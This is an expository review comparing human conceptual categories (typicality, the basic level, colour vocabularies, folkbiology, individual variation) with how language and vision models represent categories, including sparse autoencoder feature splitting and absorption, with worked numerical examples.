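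Typicality was harder to find. For each item, such as "robin", Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. At the input, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had correlations of 0.12 to 0.16 on the three data sets, and most other decoders were also below 0.2. BERT-large had 0.25 to 0.38, and Word2Vec 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated categories usually had lower correlations with the typicality ratings than the input did.

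This is probably not a fair test of whether a model represents typicality. The vector for the word "bird" also reflects how writers use the word, so it is not a prototype of birds. People use "furniture", for example, in different sentences from "sofas". The paper's text describes this test, but the headings of its result tables describe a comparison with the category's average vector, which would be closer to prototype theory.

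Using input vectors also puts many models at a disadvantage because they split uncommon words into pieces. RoBERTa, for instance, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". Shani and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces, but an average taken before the model has processed them together may contain little about ostriches. They report that the number of pieces did not explain their results, but that comparison does not show that input vectors are the right representations to test.

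Cosine similarity also depends on every direction in the space, including those unrelated to typicality. Suppose the vectors are (4, 0) for "bird", (3, 4) for "robin" and (1, 0) for "penguin". The cosine with "bird" is 0.6 for the robin and 1 for the penguin, although the first coordinate alone would rank the robin higher. A probe fitted to people's typicality ratings could find such a direction. The weak correlations are good evidence that raw similarities in these models don't match human typicality, but they don't settle whether typicality can be decoded from the vectors.

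### Are human categories inefficient?

The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress meaning aggressively while people keep "inefficient" but richer concepts. It rests on a score that adds the cost of a grouping to the detail it loses:

*L* = complexity + β × distortion.

For *N* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, the complexity is log₂*N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ᵢ log₂ *n*ᵢ. This is how many bits an item's group reveals about which item it is. The distortion is the average squared distance from each item's vector to the average of its group. Shani and colleagues set β to 1, so a low score means few bits and tight groups. They compared the human categories with k-means groups for various values of *K*, and the k-means groups always scored better.

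Both groupings were scored in the model's own vector space, and k-means works by minimising the distortion. The human categories were thus competing with an algorithm designed to win on one of the two terms. The earlier invented vectors from which "bird" was readable without a match show the effect: (1, 5) for the robin, (1, 0) for the penguin, (0, 5) for the bat and (0, 6) for the aeroplane. The scores for two groups are:

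| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin and penguin; bat and aeroplane | 1.00 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| k-means: robin, bat and aeroplane; penguin | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.14 |

The human grouping looks wasteful here only because the second number, which has nothing to do with being a bird, varies more.

When k-means uses the same number of groups as the human categories, it can add very little complexity while reducing distortion. Complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups and is greatest when they are equal. Misra and colleagues count between 50 and 60 items in each of the ten categories in Rosch's 1975 study, which gives a complexity of 3.319 bits. The maximum for ten groups is log₂10, or 3.322 bits. If k-means finds the best ten groups, it can therefore do worse than the human categories by at most 0.003 bits, whatever the vectors are. The same limit would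 hold for random vectors and for a space built from people's own similarity judgements, where nobody would conclude that people had failed to compress efficiently.

When *K* differs from the number of human categories, the outcome is not guaranteed, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling every vector quadruples the distortion and leaves the complexity unchanged, so setting β to 1 balances the two differently for each model.

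The human categories may also score high because of how psychologists drew up the lists. Rosch chose similar numbers of items for each category, which pushes complexity close to its maximum. In these data sets, human categories of roughly equal size have a complexity of about 3 bits or more before any distortion is added. An appendix gives 13 models total scores between 1.32 and 2.47. If those totals use the published formula unchanged, the models' groups must be few or very uneven in size, with most items in a handful of large groups.

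The comparison therefore confirms only that human categories differ from the k-means groups of the models' vectors, which was already clear from the agreement score of 0.55. It does not support the conclusion that models and people pursue different goals. A more informative test would place the human categories on a scale between the k-means groups and randomly shuffled ones, or score the human and k-means groupings in a space that neither came from. Shani and colleagues call their measures "one lens among many". Their typicality results do not depend on the compression score.

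Other work also fits poorly with the idea that human categories are inefficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, report that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same efficiency principle that underlies human ones, although some models end up with simpler systems. Shani and colleagues found no clear relation between their score and performance on a general knowledge test in the 13 models (a correlation of −0.20), whereas Conklin et al. (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, found that how optimally a model compresses predicts its performance on many benchmarks. The two studies measured compression differently, so both findings can be right.

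### Asking models about typical examples

Behavioural tests don't require choosing a layer or a distance measure. Misra and colleagues measured the probability that language models assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and to the matching category for each of the other items in Rosch's list. For the models of the time, these probabilities correlated with typicality at 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models generally came closer to human judgements. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did about as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the correlation may come from common phrases.

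They also tested how typicality influences reasoning, using properties with invented names so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers gave a model the sentence "robins can dax" and measured the probability it then assigned to "all birds can dax". The models again showed a modest preference for typical examples, after the researchers corrected for the tendency to repeat any phrase that had just appeared.

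In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied narrower categories, in Italian. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of things in 187 categories, such as dog, pasta and glass, then gave eight models the same task. For each category they ranked the answers by availability, which reflects how early and how often people produce an item. The best model's top answer matched people's in 25% of categories. The human data also limit this comparison, because the most available item was also the one that most people named in only 77% of categories.

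The models did somewhat better when Pedrotti and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences, such as one saying that a tumbler is a type of glass and one saying that a shot glass is. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave the sentence with the more available item the higher probability 73% of the time in categories for which people had named few kinds, and 61% of the time in those with many. Guessing would give 50%. This test counts the probability of the whole sentence, so an item may score higher just because its name is common. Misra and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring only the category word. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, so their scores are little guide to what current chatbots can do.

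Model and human judgments agree most closely when models are asked for ratings directly. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with scores of 0.60 to 0.64. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models estimated how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. These estimates are close to the quantities used in Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score. The models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 0.78 and 0.77. By contrast, the input vectors of the 32-billion-parameter version had typicality correlations of only 0.04 to 0.11 in the study by Shani and colleagues.

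The tasks and model sizes differ, but a gap this wide suggests that models can use information about which members are typical that the distances between their input vectors do not reflect. A model only needs to use that information to guess which bird a speaker probably has in mind. The distances matter when a system generalises directly from them, as the value learner with a fixed table of similarities does.

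## The basic level and how finely to divide the world

A robin is also a bird and an animal, so a developer who wants a model to divide things as people do must also decide how finely it should divide them. People usually prefer a middle level. For example, most people shown a photograph of a poodle call it a dog. Psychologists call this the basic level, the broader categories above it superordinate, and the narrower ones below it subordinate.

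### Twelve experiments on the middle level

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) argues that the basic level exists because certain properties tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs are usually good to sit on. On this account, the basic level is the broadest level at which members of a category still share many properties.

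They first asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 things at three levels, with 20 students for each thing. They kept an attribute if at least six students listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Four of the nine hierarchies gave these average numbers of shared attributes:

| Hierarchy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
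| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For manufactured things, most of the gain in attributes comes between the top and middle levels. For birds, the researchers had expected the basic level to be "sparrow" or "eagle", based on work by anthropologists, but "bird" already had 14 attributes and the narrower names added few. Trees and fish showed the same pattern.

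The other experiments used different measures and mostly pointed to the same level. When students described how they move while using an object, they gave about 12 movements in common for items such as chairs, about 12 for kitchen chairs, and one for furniture. When the researchers averaged the outlines of two objects of the same basic kind, students named the kind correctly 78% of the time. Averages of two different kinds, such as a chair and a table, were recognisable as furniture only when one of the original objects was still visible.

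Students were also fastest at matching pictures to basic names. They heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate ones. When students named pictures freely, over 98% of about 1,600 answers were basic names, even when the set contained two kinds of each object that shared the same basic name. Three-year-olds who had to pick the two matching pictures out of three were right 99% of the time when the pair was, say, two cats, but only 55% of the time when it was a cat and a fish shown with a vehicle.

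The agreement between such different measures is the best evidence that the basic level is more than a habit of speech. But the choice of materials contributed to this agreement, because Rosch and colleagues used only hierarchies in which five judges had agreed on one superordinate for each object and on at least two common subordinates. Many things, such as a phone that is also a camera, don't fit neatly into a hierarchy like this.

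### A formula for useful categories

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that this probability can never fall as a category widens. A winged thing is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird, so cue validity always favours the broadest category. The probability of the feature given the category tends to favour the narrowest category instead, since robins, for example, are more likely to fly than birds in general.

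Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, started instead from what a category is for, which they took to be predicting features. Suppose someone guesses that an item has feature *f* as often as *f* occurs in general. The guess and the feature then coincide with probability P(*f*)². If the person learns that the item belongs to category *c*, the probability becomes P(*f* | *c*)². Category utility is the gain, added up over all features and multiplied by how common the category is:

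CU(*c*) = P(*c*) × Σ [P(*f* | *c*)² − P(*f*)²].

The score for a whole level is the average over its categories.

A small invented example shows how a middle level of categories can be the best one. Eight animals form two superordinate categories of four. These divide into four basic categories in total, with two animals each, and then into eight categories of one. Each superordinate category has one feature that only its members share, each basic category has three such features, and each animal has one feature of its own.

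Each basic category has a probability of ¼. Both of its members have the superordinate feature and the three basic ones, and each of the two individual features has a probability of ½ within the category. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1 + 3 + 2 × ¼ = 4.5. Across all eight animals, two features have a probability of ½, twelve have ¼ and eight have ⅛, so their squares add up to 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 1.375. The category utility is (4.5 − 1.375) / 4, or about 0.78. The first row of the table gives the scores for all three levels, and the second row gives the scores when each superordinate category has three features and each basic category has one.

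| Features per superordinate, basic and single-item category | Superordinate | Basic | Single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.69 | **0.78** | 0.45 |
| 3, 1, 1 | **0.94** | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The animals and their groups are the same in both rows, yet the best level moves from the middle to the top. The privileged level therefore depends on which features a learner encodes. Rosch and colleagues accepted a similar point when they noted that a dog's world must be structured partly by smells that people cannot detect. A vision model trained on photographs gets no direct information about how it feels to sit on a chair or how a bird sounds, and it may encode textures that people ignore, so its best level may differ from theirs.

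The result also depends on averaging the scores at each level. If they were added up instead, the first row would be 1.38, 3.13 and 3.63, and the finest division would score highest. Under that rule it can never score lower than a coarser one, because knowing a narrower category never makes the features harder to predict on average. Averaging in effect penalizes each extra category. That is reasonable for people, who have to learn and remember a word for each one, but a large network may have room for far more.

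Corter and Gluck report that their measure, category utility, picked out the basic level in data from both natural and artificial hierarchies. *Debunking the Basic Level* proposes a competing measure, based on an ideally rational categoriser whose attention occasionally slips, and compares the two measures' predictions on eight classic experiments.

### How expertise changes the level

One student in the 1976 study had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed many more attributes for types of aeroplane than the others did, and pictured the planes from below, with their engines in view. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) followed up this observation with dog experts and birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's field.

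In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for a category such as "robin" as for "bird". Outside it, they listed far fewer at the narrower level. The average times they took to confirm that a name fitted a picture, in milliseconds, followed the same pattern:

| | Narrow name, such as "robin" or "beagle" | "Bird" or "dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
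| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Bird experts also used the narrow name for 74% of bird pictures, but dog experts did so for only 40% of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatchers spend their time telling species apart, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds.

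Tanaka and Taylor conclude that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach without creating a new basic level. Their reason is that "dog" remains the broadest category whose members share an overall shape, even for someone who knows every breed. The small example above suggests that category utility doesn't fully explain the experts' speed. If each animal has three features of its own, as many as each basic category has, category utility rises to only 0.67 at the single-item level but to 0.97 at the basic level. Practice at making fine distinctions presumably matters as well as the number of features known.

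The level also varies within a category. Murphy and Hiram Brownell found in 1985 that people confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than that it is a bird. The level varies with the task too. Medin and Waxman report in *Conceptual organization* that when American students judged how far a hidden property such as an enzyme would generalise, the privileged level was closer to "woodpecker" than to "bird", as it was for Itzaj Maya in Guatemala. A developer who wants a model to share "the" human level therefore has to specify whose level and for what purpose.

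### Do networks have a preferred level?

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, looked for the basic level in two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo (7 billion). They showed each model 50 photographs for each of 565 everyday categories and asked for the main subject "in minimal words". Llama's answers contained the category's name 60% of the time, and Molmo's 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as an expert on the picture's subject, the rates fell to 54% and 49%.

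The evidence is too weak for the paper's conclusion that the models have acquired human categorisation behaviour, including the effect of expertise. The paper counts any rate of basic names above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference, but the students in 1976 used basic names almost every time. It treats every other answer as too broad or too narrow, although some may have been synonyms or mistakes. The expert prompt also made the model name its profession first, which used up part of a 30-token limit. In one case, the model called itself a "Marinier" before describing an anchor. A model that copies the most common word in its training text will tend to say "dog" whatever categories it uses internally, so naming tests provide little evidence about its features.

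*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a classifier's uncertainty disappears one level up a human hierarchy of categories. The method places the probabilities the classifier assigns to its possible answers on the hierarchy and adds them up at each higher category. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *v* log *v*, where *v* is the probability of each option.

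Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three kinds of tree. The entropy is 1.37 bits, but it drops to zero at the level of "tree" because all the probability falls in that category. If the model assigns the same probabilities to an elephant, a mushroom and a bicycle, which share no category at the next level, the entropy stays at 1.37 bits. A measure based only on the model's confidence would treat the two cases alike.

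Boggust and colleagues applied this to an image classifier trained on 100 classes in 20 broader groups. Most of its mistakes did not follow the human groups. The classifier seemed to rely on visual similarities such as colour, whereas the human groups reflect biology and use. In one case, its predictions were split between a shark, a whale and a dolphin. This counts as a misalignment under the hierarchy because sharks are fish and the other two are mammals, but "large ocean animals" is also a good human category. The score thus depends on which human hierarchy the researcher picks. Like the naming test, this method infers the model's concepts from its outputs. The classifier was also tiny by current standards.

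Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for hierarchies in the vectors themselves. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they estimated a vector for each of more than 900 concepts from the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. Their theory predicts that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it. For example, "animal" might be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Changing "bird" to "mammal" then leaves the "animal" part unchanged. The Gemma and Llama 3 models they tested roughly followed this pattern.

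Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles arise almost automatically in spaces with so many dimensions, even for groups of words that should not have them under the theory. The geometry is therefore weak evidence that models store a human hierarchy. It does show that a vector can hold several levels at once, so a network does not have to represent only one.

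People show a basic level when they have to give one answer first, as when a child learns a word or a student presses a key. A network may differ from people mainly in that it computes its whole vector in one pass, and "animal", "bird" and "robin" may all be readable from it. Something like a preferred level could still appear during training. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli (2019) analysed simplified networks mathematically and found that, on hierarchical data, they learn broad distinctions before narrow ones because the broad ones explain more of the variation in the data. Children's first names for things, by contrast, come mostly from the middle of the hierarchy.

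### The size of the dictionary decides the size of the features

Olson and colleagues found whale and warship features in DINOv2, which suggests that some networks have units at a level people would recognise. However, these features may depend on the size of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which the researchers chose before training it.

Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, so the level of detail depended partly on the size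 of the dictionary.

Feature absorption, in which the "bird" feature fails to activate on penguins, is more troublesome because the feature misses cases it should cover. It results from how these dictionaries are trained. Suppose a network represents every bird with a direction *u* of length 1, and penguins also with a direction *v* of length 1 at right angles to it. The vector for a penguin is *u* + *v*. A dictionary with entries for *u* and *v* reconstructs it perfectly, with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with one entry along *u* and another along *u* + *v* also reconstructs it perfectly, using only the second entry with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activity, so it favours the second dictionary. Its "bird" entry is active for every bird except penguins, although the network still represents penguins as birds.

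David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented real cases of absorption in *A is for Absorption*. One feature seemed to detect words beginning with S, but did not activate on "short", because a feature for the word "short" had absorbed that information. They found that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary was not enough to solve the problem. They concluded that rewarding sparsity causes absorption when concepts form a hierarchy, as human concepts very often do.

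In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary will eventually reach the model's true units. A canonical set of units would have to be complete and atomic, meaning that no unit is missing and none breaks down into smaller ones.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some replaced entries that were already there, but others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether the larger dictionary's entries were atomic, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on those entries. Many broke down further, such as a feature for Einstein that split into parts related to science, Germany and fame. The researchers recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

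These results undermine a simple version of the demand that a model's features match human concepts. If one dictionary contains a "bird" feature and another has separate features for sparrows, gulls and penguins instead, whether the model passes the test depends on a setting the researcher chose. Training the model to fix a failure would mean changing it to suit the measurement method. Networks may still have natural units that a better method could find.

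A defender of human concepts can ask for the right hierarchy instead of the right level. A model would have such a hierarchy if "robin", "bird" and "animal" could all be read from its vectors and the narrower concepts implied the broader ones. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoders introduced by Bussmann and colleagues (2025) are a step in this direction. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the vectors by itself. This makes general features less likely to disappear, and it reduced absorption with a small loss of accuracy. But someone still has to choose the hierarchy, as the shark example shows.

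Anyone who monitors a model risks missing the exceptions in a category. A rule that protects birds whenever the "bird" entry is active will miss penguins if they have their own entry. A probe trained on all kinds of bird can avoid this problem.

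## Differences between cultures, languages and individuals

Birdwatchers and dog experts divide animals at different levels, even when they speak the same language. Across cultures, the members of a category can also differ. According to *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002), the Itza' Maya of Guatemala put bats in the same broad group as birds. A model that kept robins apart from bats would match most English speakers but not the Itza'. Anyone who proposes human concepts as a target therefore has to say whose concepts they mean, though the choice matters more in some domains than in others.

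### Colour words and colour memory

The visible spectrum has no gaps, so a language could divide it anywhere. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay showed about 330 painted chips to speakers of 20 languages, used written descriptions of 78 more languages, and argued that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories. Most of their speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English, which may have influenced their answers. Kay and others later organised the World Color Survey, which collected names for 330 chips from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 people per language. The chips people chose as the best examples of their words clustered near the colours English speakers call black, white, red, yellow, green and blue, but the boundaries between words varied much more.

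Before her work on typicality, Eleanor Rosch tested the Dani of New Guinea, who had only two basic colour words. They seemed to remember colours much as English speakers did, which suggested that people share colour concepts whatever words they use. Davidoff, Davies and Roberson tested the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour words, and came to the opposite conclusion in *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe* (1999). Berinmo speakers remembered colours better across a boundary between two of their own words than across the English boundary between green and blue, and English speakers showed the reverse. The same researchers then repeated Rosch's naming and memory experiments with the Berinmo in *Color categories are not universal* (2000).

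Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues (2005), in *Color categories*, extended this work to the Himba, semi-nomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia. Their language also has five basic colour words. One of them, *burou*, covers most blues, greens and purples. The dictionary translates another, *zoozu*, as "black", but only 35% of speakers chose a black chip as its best example, while others chose light blue or medium green.

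For the memory test, 22 Himba adults each saw a pale chip for five seconds, waited 30 seconds and then looked for it in an array of 40. The researchers compared the chips that people confused in memory with the chips they called by the same name, both for the Himba and for the Berinmo, the Dani and two groups of English speakers. In every group except the Americans, memory confusions matched the group's own naming better than they matched other groups' memory confusions.

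Himba speakers who used more distinct descriptions for colour chips also remembered more of the chips, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.47 for Berinmo speakers and only 0.08 for English speakers. These samples are small, and people who look closely at colours might both describe and remember them better. But if words do shape which colours people confuse, a developer can't assume that speakers of different languages share one colour space.

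### Why many vocabularies can be efficient

Colour vocabularies vary across languages, but only within limits. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) explains those limits as a trade-off between keeping a vocabulary simple and making clear to listeners which colour a speaker means.

Let *U* be the colour, *M* the speaker's mental representation of it and *W* the word. *M* is a spread of probabilities over similar colours, because nobody perceives or remembers a shade exactly. The complexity of a vocabulary is the number of bits that a word carries about the speaker's representation:

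I(*M*;*W*) = Σ p(*m*) q(*w* | *m*) log₂ [q(*w* | *m*) / p(*w*)],

where q(*w* | *m*) is the probability that a speaker with representation *m* uses word *w*. Its informativeness is the number of bits that a word gives a listener about the colour itself:

I(*W*;*U*) = Σ p(*w*) p(*u* | *w*) log₂ [p(*u* | *w*) / p(*u*)].

An efficient vocabulary makes I(*M*;*W*) − βI(*W*;*U*) as small as possible. The number β is the weight on informativeness relative to simplicity.

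Suppose there are four equally common shades: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. A speaker's representation gives the right shade a probability of 0.8 and the other shade of the same hue a probability of 0.2. Four possible vocabularies then have these values, in bits:

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
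| "Light" and "dark" | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| A word for each shade | 2.00 | 1.28 |

The vocabulary "light" and "dark" is as complex as "red" and "blue" but gives a listener far less information, because it separates shades that the speaker often confuses. It is not the best choice at any value of β. Of these four vocabularies, "red" and "blue" is best when β is between 1 and about 3.6, and a word for each shade is best above that. A language with two colour words and one with four can therefore both be efficient if their speakers need different amounts of detail.

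Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies are close to optimal in this sense and resemble a series of ideal vocabularies that differ only in β. The theory rules out many groupings but does not single out one human set of colour categories. A model with room for hundreds of colour words could also be efficient, at a higher β than any human language.

Simulations give some idea of how efficient vocabularies arise. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) had neural networks learn colour words from earlier networks and use them to communicate. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone or communication alone produced this result less clearly.

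Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, question two assumptions in this line of work. One is that people everywhere need to talk about the same things equally often, but the Himba, for instance, have extra colour words for the hides of cattle and goats. The other is that listeners always interpret words optimally. Le and colleagues studied words for 32 relatives in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese, which has different words for an aunt depending on whether she is the older or younger sister of one's mother or father. They used phrases such as "my mother" in written text to estimate how often people mention each relative.

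Their mathematics also shows that efficiency favours sensible groupings only once someone has specified which things people find similar. People rarely confuse their brother with their aunt, so Le and colleagues assume that speakers represent each relative without uncertainty. Complexity and informativeness then become the same quantity, and every vocabulary lies on the optimal line if listeners interpret it optimally, even one with a single word for grandmothers and nephews. The colour theory specifies similarity by starting from a shared colour space. Its success is evidence that human colour perception constrains vocabularies, but it can't establish that a shared colour space exists.

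Some limits on meaning seem to hold across languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes the overall pattern as "constrained variation". One proposed universal concerns simple words for quantity, such as "all", "some" and "few". If many people ride heavy bikes, then many people ride bikes. With "few", the inference is reversed: if few people ride bikes, then few people ride heavy bikes. "An even number of" permits neither inference, and according to the proposal, no language has a simple word for it. English speakers can still express the idea in a phrase and reason about it, so a limit on simple words needn't limit the concepts a model should have.

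### Plants and animals

People in very different societies divide living things into similar basic kinds. Atran, Medin and Ross compared scientific classifications with the way several Maya and American groups sorted local plants and animals. The correlation averaged 0.75 at the level of "oak" and "robin", and about 0.5 when they included broader categories.

Americans and Itza' Maya also favour the level of "oak" for inference, as John Coley, Douglas Medin and Scott Atran reported in 1997. They used categories at five levels, such as swamp white oak, white oak, oak, tree and plant. They asked, for example, whether all, some or no other trees would be susceptible to a disease if all white oaks were. In both groups, most people extended a property of white oaks to all oaks, but few extended a property of oaks to all trees.

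When naming a bird or tree, students at Northwestern University near Chicago mostly say just "bird" or "tree", while the Itza' overwhelmingly use narrower names. The students can evidently expect oaks to be alike without being able to recognise one. Atran, Medin and colleagues (2001), in *Folkbiology Doesn't Come from Folkpsychology*, take this as support for the idea that people everywhere assume a kind such as oak has its own underlying nature. English may also give the students a clue that oaks are alike, because "white oak" contains "oak" but "oak" doesn't contain "tree". Either way, a developer would get one target from the students' naming and another from their inferences.

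The groups also reason differently. Suppose river birches and paper birches get one disease, while white pines and weeping willows get another. Students tend to pick the second disease as the one more likely to affect all trees, because pines and willows are less alike than two birches. American tree experts most often chose the birches' disease, because birches catch diseases easily and grow over a wide area. Alejandro López and colleagues reported in 1997 that the Itza' likewise drew on ecological knowledge when reasoning about mammals, while American students relied more on similarity.

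Typicality judgements also vary with knowledge. For the Itza', the "true bird" is the ocellated turkey, a large and striking game bird. American tree experts and birdwatchers also judged typicality by ideals, such as height for trees. Rosch and Mervis's account, in which typical members share many attributes with other members, may therefore describe the judgements of people who know relatively little about plants and animals. If so, training a model to reproduce students' ratings would teach it a novice's concept.

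Atran, Medin and Ross object to treating students as the norm. They asked Itza' Maya, American birdwatchers and students to sort 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from Guatemala into nested groups. On the Chicago birds, the average correlation with scientific classification was 0.4 for the students and 0.5 for the Itza', who had never seen these birds in the wild. On the Guatemalan birds, it was 0.3 for the students and 0.6 for the Itza'. The birdwatchers had the highest correlations on both sets. Scientific classification is only one possible standard, but a developer who wants a model to reason well about birds has good reason not to use the students' groupings as the target.

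Some findings that seemed true of all children vary between cultures. Young children in Boston readily extended new biological properties from humans to animals, and favoured inferences from humans to bugs over those from bees to bugs. Psychologists concluded that children everywhere begin with a human-centred idea of life. Atran, Medin and colleagues gave a similar task to Yukatek Maya children and adults in Mexico, asking whether an invented substance found inside one animal would also be inside others. Averaged across the age groups, participants extended the property from dogs to other mammals 95% of the time, but from humans to other mammals only 57% of the time. City children may reason from humans because they know more about people than about any other animal.

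### Different names for the same bottles

People can also agree about similarity while disagreeing about names. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues showed photographs of 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish. The participants named each container and sorted the photographs into groups by physical, functional and overall similarity.

English speakers most often called 19 of the 60 photographed objects jars, 16 bottles and 15 "containers". Mandarin speakers called 40 of the objects *píng*. Spanish speakers called 28 of them *frasco* and used 14 other names for the rest. Some categories only partly overlapped across languages, so the languages weren't just dividing the same large groups more or less finely. But the three groups of speakers sorted the photographs much more similarly than they named them.

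What a container is called depends partly on history, which similarity doesn't capture. Manufacturers may keep an old name for a container after changing its shape, and speakers learn the name along with the product. A model could therefore judge the similarity of containers much as people do and still put the boundary of "bottle" in the wrong place for Spanish. A developer could reasonably aim to match people's sorting and have the model learn the names separately for each language. The method limits this conclusion, since sorting photographs of familiar packaging encourages people to use shape and function, which are much the same everywhere.

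### Two people with the same word

Speakers of the same language can also differ. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and judged which item in each of 36 pairs was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Everyone saw each question twice.

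When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between people at 50% and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That reading can't be right for questions with two possible answers. If a share *p* of people choose the whale, two people picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. An average of 50% would require an even split on every question, even about the whale and the penguin. The reported agreement for individual concepts also ranges from 33% to 62%, and 33% is below that minimum. The researchers must have measured something stricter than the share of matching answers, perhaps agreement beyond chance.

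The stronger evidence comes from how people's answers cluster. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. The model adds a cluster only when doing so explains the answers sufficiently better, and it allows for the inconsistency people showed when they answered twice. They found 5 to 13 clusters per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The probability that two people belonged to the same cluster was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

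To estimate how many clusters exist beyond the sample, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. In its basic form, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of clusters found among *n* people, *f*₁ is how many clusters contain one person and *f*₂ is how many contain two. If 90 people fall into ten clusters, four with one person and two with two, the estimate is about 14. Many one-person clusters suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. With a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns exist.

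A second experiment supports the finding that people differ consistently. Another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the analysis again found 6 to 11 clusters per animal. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

If people vary smoothly in how much weight they give to size and to biology, a clustering method will still divide them into groups, and more data may produce more groups. So there may not be thirty separate concepts of a finch. Two people can agree on which birds are finches while disagreeing about whether a finch is more like a whale or an ostrich. Individual differences are therefore a bigger problem for matching people's similarity judgements than for getting a model to label finches correctly.

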